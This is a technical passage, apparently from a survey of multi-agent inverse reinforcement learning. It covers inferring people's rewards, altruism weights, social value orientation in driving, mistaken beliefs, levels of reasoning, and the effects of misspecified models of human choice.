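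Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora assume that agents share responsibility for a limit equally, so their solver would still return a single answer, $w = 5$. But on most roads, the person behind is responsible for keeping the distance, so the solver's answer may make a reckless cyclist look cautious.

The features can also be wrong. Suppose the woman is tired and wants to reach only 8 m, and her true $w$ is 1. She and the man would again stop at 3.5 m and 6.5 m. An observer who assumes she is aiming for 12 m will infer a $w$ of 5, and the predictions will match the record exactly. If the man then slows down and gets only as far as 4 m, the observer will predict that she leaves a gap of 2.3 m, but she will actually leave 1.3 m. Seeing her ride with nobody in front would expose the mistake, because she would stop at 4 m instead of the predicted 6 m.

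Local equilibria cause a different kind of error. If two pedestrians passed on the left but the solver finds the equilibrium in which they pass on the right, trying to fix the prediction by adjusting the weights won't work and may badly distort them. Starting the solver from the recorded paths helps with past encounters, but not when a robot has to predict which side someone will choose.

### More agents

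Large groups are difficult partly because the number of equations grows faster than the number of agents. In Peters and colleagues' formulation, each agent has a multiplier for every part of the joint state. If each car's state has four numbers, there are 16 multipliers per time step for two cars, 100 for five and 1,600 for 20. Their largest test had five cars. Filters like the one in *LUCIDGames* also have to solve more games at each update as the number of unknown weights grows, and each game is larger when there are more agents.

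Accuracy also falls as the number of agents grows. In Liu, Niu and colleagues' tests, the average distance between planned and demonstrated positions was 0.13 with two agents, 3.21 with four and 18.63 with 20.

A common way to save time is to model only the agents who seem to be interacting, as Mehr and colleagues did when they treated the leading car as an obstacle. This works if the agents left out don't react. If the leading driver had sped up to make room, the method could have wrongly attributed the extra space to the merging driver's caution.

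## Separating self-interest from concern for others

A driver who leaves extra room for a merging car may like having space around her, or she may want the other driver to get in. The methods described so far don't separate these motives, because they infer a single reward function for everything she wants.

A machine that tries to help people needs to know whether they are acting out of self-interest or concern for others. Suppose a cook called Ana passes a tomato to her colleague Ben, who puts it in the pot. If Ana wants soup delivered, a kitchen robot can help her by delivering it, but if she only wants to help Ben, delivering soup on his days off doesn't help her.

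### The altruism weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis split each agent's reward into a private part and a share of everyone else's. In a group $g$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$ maximises

$$R_i^{g} = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i\, r_{\text{others}}, \qquad r_{\text{others}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\in g,\,j\neq i} r_j(s,a_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's private reward and $\lambda_i$ is its altruism weight. An agent with a weight of 0 is purely selfish. At 1, it cares as much about the others' average private reward as about its own. At −1, it values a loss to the others as much as an equal gain for itself. Jack Sawyer proposed this scale in 1966.

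The model includes the two extreme kinds of game as special cases. The agents' rewards always sum to zero if every weight is −1, and they are identical if every weight is $n-1$.

Each agent's private reward depends only on the state and that agent's own action, so Ana can't change Ben's reward in the current step. Her concern for him affects her actions only through the states they lead to, such as one with a tomato within his reach. In a one-shot game, the altruism weight would not affect behaviour, so no observer could infer it.

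### Why it helps to change partners

Suppose that on shifts with Ben, Ana works as if each delivered soup were worth 1 to her, and that a soup is also worth 1 to Ben. Her private reward for a soup could be 1, with an altruism weight of 0. It could also be 0 with a weight of 1, or 0.6 with a weight of 0.4. More shifts with Ben won't distinguish between these possibilities.

But if Ana also works with Cara, who doesn't care about soup, only Ana's private reward counts on those shifts. If Ana then works as if a soup were worth 0.6, her private reward is 0.6 and her altruism weight is 0.4.

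This calculation requires the observer to know what a soup is worth to Ben and Cara, who may have mixed motives of their own. The observer can try to separate their motives in the same way, by watching Ben with both Ana and Cara, and Cara with both Ana and Ben. Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem states that when $n+1$ agents are each observed in two different groups, the observer can recover every altruism weight exactly and every private reward up to a constant if and only if a rank condition holds for each agent. Three groups can be enough, which for a two-person kitchen means observing three cooks in pairs.

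For each action $a$, let $T_a^g$ be the matrix of transition probabilities that the agent faces in group $g$, averaged over what its partners do. For an agent with $m$ actions, observed in groups $g$ and $g'$, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T_{a_1}^{g} & I-\gamma T_{a_1}^{g'}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T_{a_m}^{g} & I-\gamma T_{a_m}^{g'}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

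This is the highest rank the matrix can have, so adding a constant is the only shaping change that fits both groups, as in Rolland and colleagues' test for two environments. Here the environments differ in the partners' habits, so the condition fails if Ben and Cara behave identically.

The theorem seems to need the further condition that the two partners' expected rewards differ. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue in their proof that this must be true if the partners behave differently. But Ben and Cara could behave differently and still be as well off as each other in every state. Ana's concern for them would then look the same in both groups, and the observer might be unable to tell it from her private reward. Partners' expected rewards also have to vary from state to state, because nobody can help a person who is equally well off whatever happens.

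Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties make the weight hard to measure. In the example, the weight is the change in how Ana seems to value soup $(1-0.6)$ divided by the difference in what soup is worth to her partners $(1-0)$. If soup were worth 1 to Ben and 0.9 to Cara, an error of 0.05 in the measured change would shift the estimated weight by 0.5.

### What the theorem assumes

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know one another's private rewards. They consider this reasonable for people who know each other well, since strangers would change their behaviour as they learned what the others wanted. They also assume that each agent has the same altruism weight towards everyone.

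The theorem also assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), that they all share the same known precision, and that the equilibrium is unique. A game can have several such equilibria, as in the stag hunt. The proof would still hold in that case, but a method that computes only one equilibrium for each candidate reward could go wrong.

### Two ways to estimate the weights

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods. Both start with a prior belief about the private rewards, altruism weights and precision, update it using the recordings, and return a range of plausible values for all three.

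The direct reward posterior (DRP) computes the QRE of every group for each candidate $\mathbf{R}$, which contains everyone's private rewards and altruism weights. It then scores the candidate by how probable it makes the recorded actions:

$$P(\mathbf{R}\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\mathbf{R})\prod_{g}\prod_{(s,\mathbf{a})}\int \pi^*_{\mathbf{R}_g}(\mathbf{a}\mid s;\beta)\,dP(\beta).$$

The integral averages over possible values of the precision. This method is slow because it has to solve so many games.

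The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) instead starts from the behaviour, sampling policies that could have produced the recordings for each group. It then weights each candidate reward by $e^{-c\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ measures how far those policies are from equilibrium under that reward, and $c$ sets how strictly to penalise that distance.

One version of $\Delta$ is the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy. The other, the policy stability gap, compares each agent's policy with a logit response to what the others are doing:

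$$\Delta = \max_i \sum_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot\mid s)\bigr), \qquad \sigma_i(a\mid s)\propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a)\bigr).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\bar{Q}_i$ is the expected return from an action. This version only has to evaluate the sampled policies, without solving for an equilibrium or even a best response. PORP tolerates departures from QRE, but the stability gap is zero only at a QRE, so QRE remains the standard of good play, although Villin and Dimitrakakis present PORP as free of the QRE assumption.

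They tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents took turns playing in groups of three, with altruism weights between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, from either one group or all four. These are the squared errors in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

| | Four groups | One group |
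|---|---|---|
| PORP with stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | | 3.313 |

If guessing means picking any weight from −5 to 5, a score of 0.024 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6, and a score of 0.352 to one of about 2.4. Regrouping the agents therefore made PORP much more accurate without extra data.

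DRP did almost as well with one group, which is surprising given the theorem. The games may have been easier than the theorem's worst case. Every private reward was 0 or 1, and the methods were limited to rewards between 0 and 1, which rules out many of the shaping changes that a single group leaves open. DRP was less reliable in a second set of games with four players, where its errors grew with more recordings. It also took about 100 minutes per three-player game, compared with six for PORP with the stability gap.

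Both methods depend on a sensible prior for the private rewards. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made this prior almost flat, the estimated rewards were no better than guesses.

### An AI in the kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis next tested whether an AI could use the inferred rewards to help someone. They simulated a small kitchen based on the game Overcooked, with three chefs who work in pairs. One chef values delivering soup, one values cooking it and one values both. The chefs can pass each other ingredients or get in each other's way, for instance by blocking the pot. All three are selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0.

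After inferring the private rewards from 1,000 recordings, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI that maximised

$$\hat{r}_{\text{replaced}} + \lambda_{\text{AI}}\,\hat{r}_{\text{partner}}.$$

They set $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ to values from −8 to 8, while the remaining chef pursued their own true private reward. They compared how well that chef did when paired with this AI and when paired with one that knew the true rewards. The partner-value error, which measures the difference, was 0.025 for PORP with recordings of all three pairs. It was 0.450 for MAMQL and 0.548 for an AI that copied the replaced chef.

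MAMQL had recordings of only one pair of chefs. When PORP was also limited to one pair, its error rose to 0.330, so most of its advantage came from using recordings of the chefs with different partners.

When the researchers told the MAMQL-based AI to be more altruistic, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ana and Ben both have an altruism weight of −0.25, and an observer mistakes everything each of them wants for a private reward. An AI replaces Ana, with instructions to be slightly kind to Ben ($\lambda_{\text{AI}}=0.1$). It maximises

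$$(r_A - 0.25\,r_B) + 0.1\,(r_B - 0.25\,r_A) = 0.975\,r_A - 0.15\,r_B,$$

so it is slightly hostile to him.

This mistake would disappear with $\lambda_{\text{AI}}$ above 0.25, so it can't explain why large weights also failed to help. Shaping may be part of the reason. The rewards that MAMQL infers from one pair can include shaping changes that cancel out only if the partner behaves as it did in the recordings. If the AI behaves differently from the chef it replaces, these changes no longer cancel out. The more weight the AI gives to its partner's inferred reward, the more it acts on the resulting errors.

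The kitchen provides better evidence about the private rewards than about the altruism weights. PORP's error for the weights was 0.008, but if guessing again means picking a weight between −5 and 5, this corresponds to a typical error of roughly 0.3. The chefs' true weights spanned only 0.25, so assuming that they were all purely selfish would have been more accurate. The error in the weights didn't harm the AI, because it used only the private rewards.

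### Social value orientation in driving

Researchers who work on self-driving cars often describe the same trade-off with an angle. Social value orientation (SVO) is a measure from psychology of how a person weighs their own rewards against someone else's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write a driver's total reward as

$$\cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2,$$

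where $r_1$ is her own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's and $\varphi_1$ is her SVO. Dividing by $\cos(\varphi_1)$ shows that her altruism weight is $\tan(\varphi_1)$. An angle of 0° therefore means a weight of 0, 45° means 1 and −45° means −1. At 90°, she cares only about the other driver, which no finite weight can express.

Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from recordings of a US motorway and let the angle vary between drivers. For each candidate angle, their method computes a Nash equilibrium to predict the driver's path. It favours the angles for which the predicted path is closest to the driver's actual path.

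They tested this on 92 merges, against a baseline in which each driver treats the others as obstacles that stay in their lanes:

| Model | Squared position error relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each driver | 0.821 |
| Game with angles updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The angles improved the predictions more than the game did on its own. Together they reduced squared error by about 25%, which corresponds to a reduction of about 13% in the typical distance between predicted and actual positions.

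However, adding an adjustable number for each driver can improve predictions even if that number doesn't measure concern for others. In one merge, a driver's estimated angle was selfish at first, became more prosocial as he dropped back to let a car in, and returned to selfish once it had merged, all within seconds. The angle seems to describe the manoeuvre more than his character. *SocialTraj* (2025), a more recent method for predicting paths, instead assumes that social preferences stay steady over short periods.

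Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. But merging drivers are running out of road, and if the learned reward understates this urgency, the inferred social value orientation angle will make them seem more competitive than they are. Observing the same driver in both positions would help separate her character from her situation.

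The range of angles also affects what a method can detect. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) presents a real-time measure of SVO limited to angles between 0° and 90°, because both rewards in its formula are always positive. The measure therefore can't rate a driver who is trying to obstruct someone as worse than selfish.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own. It also points out that drivers usually can't see where others are trying to go, so they can care about a stranger's safety and comfort but not about the stranger's goal. This is a problem for Villin and Dimitrakakis's model too, since it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's private reward.

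*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real drivers act as a team, using recordings of 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. It compares a model in which each driver minimises their own cost with one in which all the drivers minimise the group's total cost, which corresponds to an altruism weight of $n-1$ for everyone.

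After separate calibration, the two models reproduced the recorded paths almost equally well, with average errors of 1.00 m for the selfish model and 1.05 m for the cooperative one. A driver who gives way out of kindness can look like one who strongly dislikes conflict, so a good fit is weak evidence about motives. When the models predicted the movements of vehicles outside the calibration data from their routes alone, the selfish model did slightly better (7.45 m against 7.77 m). In a smaller test where the models were also given each vehicle's end point, they did not differ significantly. Khakpour and colleagues didn't test intermediate weights on other drivers' interests, so drivers could still have some concern for one another.

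### Motives that a single weight leaves out

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), a review of the evidence from economics, concludes that a large majority of people have some concern for others. A model with no altruism weight is therefore wrong about most people. But the review also discusses merit, luck, reciprocity, guilt and the wish to look good, which a fixed altruism weight can't represent.

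Concern for others can also depend on who is better off. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) identified three types of people in its experiments, none purely selfish. All three types gave more weight to another person's payoff when they were ahead than when they were behind. Suppose Ana's weight on Ben's reward is 0.4 when she is ahead of him and −0.2 when she is behind. An observer who has recorded her only when she was ahead will predict that she helps him in both situations, although she would try to reduce his reward when she was behind.

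People stayed in the same type over time. According to the 2016 working paper by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, knowing someone's type also helped predict their behaviour in other games, and separate estimates for each person added little. A robot that meets a stranger might therefore need only a few observations to work out their type.

Reciprocity is harder to deal with, because it breaks the assumption that makes regrouping work. Suppose a soup is worth 0.6 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 0.5 to Cara. Ana gives Ben's reward a weight of 0.4 because he helps her, and gives Cara's no weight because Cara doesn't. She will work as if a soup were worth 1 on shifts with Ben and 0.6 on shifts with Cara. An observer who assumes that she has the same weight towards both will solve

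$$r_A + \lambda_A = 1, \qquad r_A + 0.5\,\lambda_A = 0.6,$$

and infer an altruism weight of 0.8 and a private reward of only 0.2. A third partner can expose the mistake. If Ana works with a robot and knows that it gets nothing from soup, the observer will predict that she works as if a soup were worth 0.2, but she will work as if it were worth 0.6.

Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting the altruism weight depend on the situation and what has happened so far. That could cover both fairness and reciprocity, but it would add unknowns, so the observer would need to see each person with more partners and in more situations.

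Observing someone with different partners doesn't reveal a concern for reputation if the same people are always watching. If Ana helps her colleagues because the manager can see her, she will help whoever is on shift, just as an altruist would. To tell the two motives apart, the observer would have to record her when the manager is away, and she would have to believe that nobody else was watching.

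## Mistaken beliefs and irrational choices

Suppose the person from the two-driver example meets the cautious driver, who yields 90% of the time, but mistakes him for the pushy one and yields. An observer who assumes she knows his habits will infer that $c \ge 9g$, although the true value is $5g$. Under the inferred reward, she would yield to anyone who goes more than 10% of the time. In fact, she will stop yielding to the cautious driver once she learns who he is.

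Equilibrium methods make this error because they assume that people correctly anticipate one another. An observer who drops the assumption has to infer what people believe as well as what they want.

### Two people in different games

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, extend inverse dynamic games to agents who misjudge one another's goals. They call the usual approach level-1 inference, because it assumes that only the observer is unsure of anyone's goals. In their own approach, level-2 inference, the agents can be wrong too. (These levels are not the steps of reasoning in level-k models.)

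Agent $i$ knows its own objective and estimates everyone else's. Together these form a list $\Theta^i$, which defines the game $\Gamma(\Theta^i)$ that the agent thinks it is in. The agent computes a Nash equilibrium of that game and carries out its own part. The actual behaviour therefore combines parts of different equilibria, with the first agent's actions coming from an equilibrium of $\Gamma(\Theta^1)$, the second agent's from an equilibrium of $\Gamma(\Theta^2)$, and so on. The observer searches for the lists $\Theta^1, \dots, \Theta^N$ that make the recorded paths most likely.

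The two cyclists from earlier show how this works. The woman behind gives spacing a weight $w$ of 5, so she plans to stop at 3.5 m and expects the man in front to stop at 6.5 m. Suppose he thinks her weight is 1. He then expects her to stop at 5 m and plans to stop at 7 m himself. They end up at 3.5 m and 7 m, which is not an equilibrium of the real game. Level-2 inference uses her position to find her weight and his position to find $\hat{w}$, the weight he thinks she has:

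$$2+\frac{12}{3+w} = 3.5, \qquad 6+\frac{4}{3+\hat{w}} = 7.$$

The solution is $w = 5$ and $\hat{w} = 1$. Level-1 inference adjusts only $w$, and its best fit of about 4.3 predicts neither position correctly.

If level-1 inference can also adjust the man's weight on spacing, it fits both positions exactly, with a weight of 10 for her and 4 for him. His true weight is 1, so both cyclists seem to care far more about a 4 m gap than they do. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that people understood each other.

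For linear-quadratic games, Khan and colleagues bound the smallest prediction error that level-1 inference can achieve. The upper bound grows with the square of the difference between the game each agent thinks it is in and the real one, so the error is small when beliefs are nearly right. They take their lower bound to show that the error must grow as the agents' beliefs diverge. But in the proof they overlook that level-1 inference can choose each agent's objective separately to match what that agent did, as with the cyclists' weights of 10 and 4. In their simulated games, the level-1 error rose sharply as beliefs diverged, while the level-2 error stayed lower.

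### The lane-change deadlock

Khan and colleagues' main test is a simulated lane change. Two cars travel side by side on a two-lane road. Both drivers want the top lane, which one already occupies, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants, and they get stuck beside each other. An observer who assumes they know each other's goals might conclude that both are content to stay in their lanes, and would then fail to predict that the car in the bottom lane will move over.

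Khan and colleagues ran 64 simulations, varying the drivers' beliefs about each other. When these beliefs were correct, the lane change was safe. Moderate mistakes sometimes led to aggressive manoeuvres, and large ones often led to deadlock. Real drivers who were stuck would probably revise their beliefs, but the simulated drivers never did, even though they replanned every 0.3 seconds.

In one encounter that began with a deadlock, the observer received positions with a typical error of 10 cm and updated its estimates from the latest 1.5 seconds. Both drivers were aiming for the middle of the top lane, 1 m from the edge of the road. Both methods started with a guess at the centre of the road, 2 m from the edge. Their first estimates stayed near that guess, but both eventually found the true targets.

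Level-2 inference also recovered what the second driver believed about the first, but only once the second car began to change lanes. During the deadlock, it wrongly indicated that each driver thought the other was aiming for the centre of the road. It never fully recovered the first driver's belief about the second, though it identified the right lane. Once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected what the first driver did.

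### More unknowns from the same data

With one unknown target per driver, level-1 inference estimates two numbers in the lane change and level-2 inference estimates four. In general, level-2 inference multiplies the number of unknowns by the number of agents. Five drivers with four weights each have 20 unknown weights if they know one another's goals, but 100 if each has their own view of everyone's goals.

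The extra unknowns also change what can be inferred from each observation. The man's position is evidence about the woman's weight on spacing when the cyclists know each other's goals, but in level-2 inference it is evidence only about his belief, $\hat{w}$. That belief is hard to measure, because an error of 10 cm in his position shifts the estimate by about 1.6 when the true value is 5.

Noise can therefore look like a misunderstanding. In the earlier example, the cyclists understood each other, but a noisy sensor recorded them at 3.7 m and 6.4 m. From those positions, level-2 inference would estimate her weight at about 4.1 and his belief about it at 7.

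The best explanation is also harder to find. Khan and colleagues give a linear-quadratic game in which two sets of candidate objectives and beliefs have losses of 0.06 and 0.60, while the set halfway between them has a loss of 0.40. If the problem were convex, the loss at the halfway point could not exceed the average of the two, 0.33. A search can therefore get stuck at a wrong explanation, as may have happened during the deadlock.

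Even level-2 inference assumes that each agent thinks the others see the game as it does. If the woman knew about the man's mistake, she would expect him at 7 m and move up to about 3.9 m. Level-2 inference would then estimate her weight as about 3.5 instead of 5. Modelling what she thinks he believes would fix this but add still more unknowns.

### Teammates who learn as they work

An observer can avoid some of these unknowns by inferring what people would have learned from what they saw. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) do this in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* for teams whose members don't know one another's goals at first. Theory of mind is the ability to explain others' actions by their beliefs and desires.

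The observer first lists some profiles, which are reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have. After each of the teammate's actions $a$, Bayes' rule updates the probability $b(m)$ of each profile $m$:

$$b'(m) \propto \Pr(a \mid m)\, b(m).$$

Suppose a helpful teammate would answer a call for help 80% of the time and a task-focused one 20%. If both types are equally likely at first, one answered call raises the probability that the teammate is helpful to 80%. The method then runs single-agent IRL for each person, simulating the teammate according to these probabilities at each moment. It can therefore explain a person's early reluctance to cooperate as doubt about the teammate rather than a lack of interest in the task.

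Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task in which a medic and an explorer have to evacuate each victim together. In the first test, the two agents knew each other's goals. From 16 recordings of 25 steps, the method inferred these weights for the explorer:

| | True weight | Given the medic's true goals | Profiles include the true goals | Profiles exclude the true goals |
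|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going to a teammate who calls | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The medic's weights from the two sets of profiles were very close to those inferred from the true goals, but the explorer's were not, although Wu and colleagues describe both as very close. The medic's weights contained errors even when the method was given the explorer's true goals. For example, it put the value of waiting at 0.27, when the true value was 0.03. All these rewards still produced behaviour similar to the demonstrators'. When the method assumed that each teammate had the opposite of its real goals, the weights never settled.

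In a second test, the demonstrators did learn about each other as they worked. The inferred rewards again reproduced their behaviour well, but Wu and colleagues don't report the weights. The method also depends on people starting from something like the listed profiles and updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### How many steps ahead people think

People can know each other's goals and still mispredict each other's actions. In level-k models, a level-1 driver expects the other driver to go half the time, while a level-2 driver goes because she expects a level-1 driver to yield. An observer who mistakes her for a level-1 driver will wrongly conclude that $c \le g$, meaning that the harm of a collision is no greater than the benefit of going first.

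Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, infer each driver's intelligence level together with the rewards. Level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects. For each guess at the rewards, the method computes how a noisy driver at each level would act, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate each driver's level from the recorded actions. It then adjusts the rewards to make those actions more likely, averaging over the possible levels, and repeats the process.

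They used recordings of real drivers at a forced merge, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. They compared their method with one that gives every driver the same depth of reasoning, and with one in which each driver responds to the other's known path. Their method reproduced 93% of the drivers' decisions about whether to yield, compared with 73% for the fixed-depth method and 60% for the known-path method. Its paths were 38% closer to the real ones than those of the fixed-depth method.

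The inferred rewards also differed. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with right of way cared more about progress and comfort. With a fixed depth, both seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. For the driver with right of way, the known-path method inferred a reward that emphasised either safety or progress, depending on where the search started.

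Nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so the evidence for the first set is that it predicts better and seems plausible. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun also assume that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter, but they note that this may be wrong at the start, when drivers seemed to compete to out-think each other.

### Noise and bias

Level-k models still assume that, apart from noise, people choose sensibly given what they expect. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts* (Bergerson, 2021) reviews methods for learning from people who don't. It distinguishes noise, which varies by chance, from bias, which pushes choices in the same direction each time. When a tired footballer misplaces some passes, that is noise. If he is biased towards whatever is nearby, he will keep shooting when a distant teammate is better placed,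 and an observer who allows only for noise will conclude that he dislikes passing.

Bergerson found that most methods for handling imperfect choices extended maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes noisy but otherwise sensible behaviour. These methods worked under moderate noise, but in one set of simulated games, those for competing players performed worse once the noise exceeded about a tenth of the signal's size, while a method for cooperating players was more robust. For zero-sum games, *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) instead assumes only that the players do reasonably well, not that their strategies are optimal.

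In a review, Bergerson suggests that modelling specific biases could make multi-agent methods more accurate, as it has for single agents. But Bergerson warns that such models could mislead an observer if a person's biases change over time.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can infer nothing about people's rewards from their behaviour without assumptions about how they choose. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any $\pi$, every reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

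Our driver yields to the pushy driver and goes against the cautious one. At least four explanations fit:

| How she chooses | What she values |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | −10 for a collision, 2 for going first |
| Takes the worst action | 10 for a collision, −2 for going first |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |

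Observing her with new opponents and on new roads, which helps with shaping and averaging, doesn't help here because all four explanations can match her behaviour in every possible situation. A machine that accepted the second explanation would try to help her by arranging collisions.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The second explanation differs from the first by only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The explanations based on habit and on a reward for doing whatever she does are close to the shortest possible, since they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour.

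A realistic account of a person would be longer. It would have to state, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. It would also have to settle which of her choices are mistakes, which people disagree about across cultures, within them and even with themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details add information that isn't in the behaviour, and conjecture that a preference for simplicity therefore counts against the realistic account. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

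### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Their result doesn't rule out inferring rewards, but the observer has to supply some assumptions of this kind.

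Psychology is one source of such assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that allow for people's attitudes to risk and their tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. But psychology doesn't always settle what to count as a mistake. Suppose a driver goes only if the chance that the other driver goes is below 1 in 11. Her behaviour fits a collision worth −20, or one worth −10 that she weighs twice as heavily when she decides. Even if we know that many people give losses extra weight, we can't infer from this whether the extra weight is part of what she values.

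Another approach is to get separate evidence about people's errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines the behaviour of an optimal expert with that of less skilled ones, given a known limit on how much reward their mistakes lose. Suppose our driver chooses optimally and going first is worth 2. Her choices against the pushy and cautious drivers then imply only that the penalty $c$ for a collision is at most 18. Now add a learner with the same payoffs who always goes against the pushy driver. If we know that this lowers the learner's average payoff by at most 9 per meeting, then $0.9c - 0.2 \le 9$, so the penalty is at most about 10.2.

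The observer has to learn how large people's mistakes are from other evidence, such as tasks where their goals are known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the reward and the model of how people choose in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Evidence from inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence. But we would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and this kind of interpretation is much harder with a brain.

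An observer can also keep several models of choice and act on the conclusions they share. A driver who yielded to the cautious driver may fear collisions or may have misjudged him. Both explanations predict that she will yield next time, but they differ on what she would do once she knew he was cautious. An observer that considers both can identify where it needs more evidence. This works only if the observer has already excluded the planner that takes the worst action, since the reward inferred with that planner would conflict with the others on everything.

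### How wrong the model can be

Every practical model of human choice is wrong in some way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors still leave the inferred reward good enough in the single-agent case. They test whether it has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order.

A model that assumes optimal choice tolerates no misspecification, whether the aim is to identify the best policies or to rank policies correctly. The logit model still identifies the best policies if people take every action with some probability and the best actions most often, even if their errors don't follow the logit formula. To rank policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the logit model's precision parameter.

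Suppose our driver takes the better action 60% of the time against both the pushy and the cautious driver, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes logit choice with a precision of 1 will correctly infer that she should yield to the pushy driver and go against the cautious one, but will also infer that $c = g$, when really $c = 5g$. The observer will then think she should go against a driver who goes a third of the time, which would lower her payoff by an average of 2 per meeting. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the observer recorded her.

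None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. Suppose our pharmacist, whose discount factor is 0.9, is indifferent about opening a shop that would earn 10 a year from next year onwards. Opening must then cost her 90. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 will infer a cost of 190. The observer will then think she should refuse a two-year lease that would earn 60 a year, although it is worth about 103 to her, which is more than her actual cost.

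The models are not robust to wrong transition probabilities either. For one driver, these probabilities depend partly on the other driver's habits, which affect what happens after she acts. If she is mistaken about those habits, her behaviour fits different transition probabilities from those the observer uses.

These results require the best policies to match exactly, so they don't show how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and at most 1 otherwise. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

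Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every reward function under consideration, so knowing more about the reward can help. For example, if only one transition earns any reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which the wrong model of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more realistic.

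## Checking inferred rewards against recorded behaviour

An inferred reward can be badly wrong if the model of how agents choose is wrong, so researchers need to check it. They can't directly observe what a person values, so they can only test whether the inferred reward predicts new behaviour, or try the method on simulated agents whose rewards they chose themselves.

### Predicting held-out actions

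The most common check is to fit the reward to part of the recordings and see how well it predicts the rest. When there are only a few distinct actions, researchers often report accuracy, the share of actions that the model predicts correctly. A more sensitive measure is log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actions people took, where higher is better. For paths, the usual measures are the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and the distance between the final positions.

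A wrong reward can do well on all of these checks. If all the recordings pair the person from the two-driver example with the pushy driver, the fixed reward of −8.8 for going predicts the held-out meetings exactly as well as her true payoffs do. A policy copied from the recordings would also pass, but both the policy and the fixed reward would fail with the cautious driver.

### Comparing with a known reward

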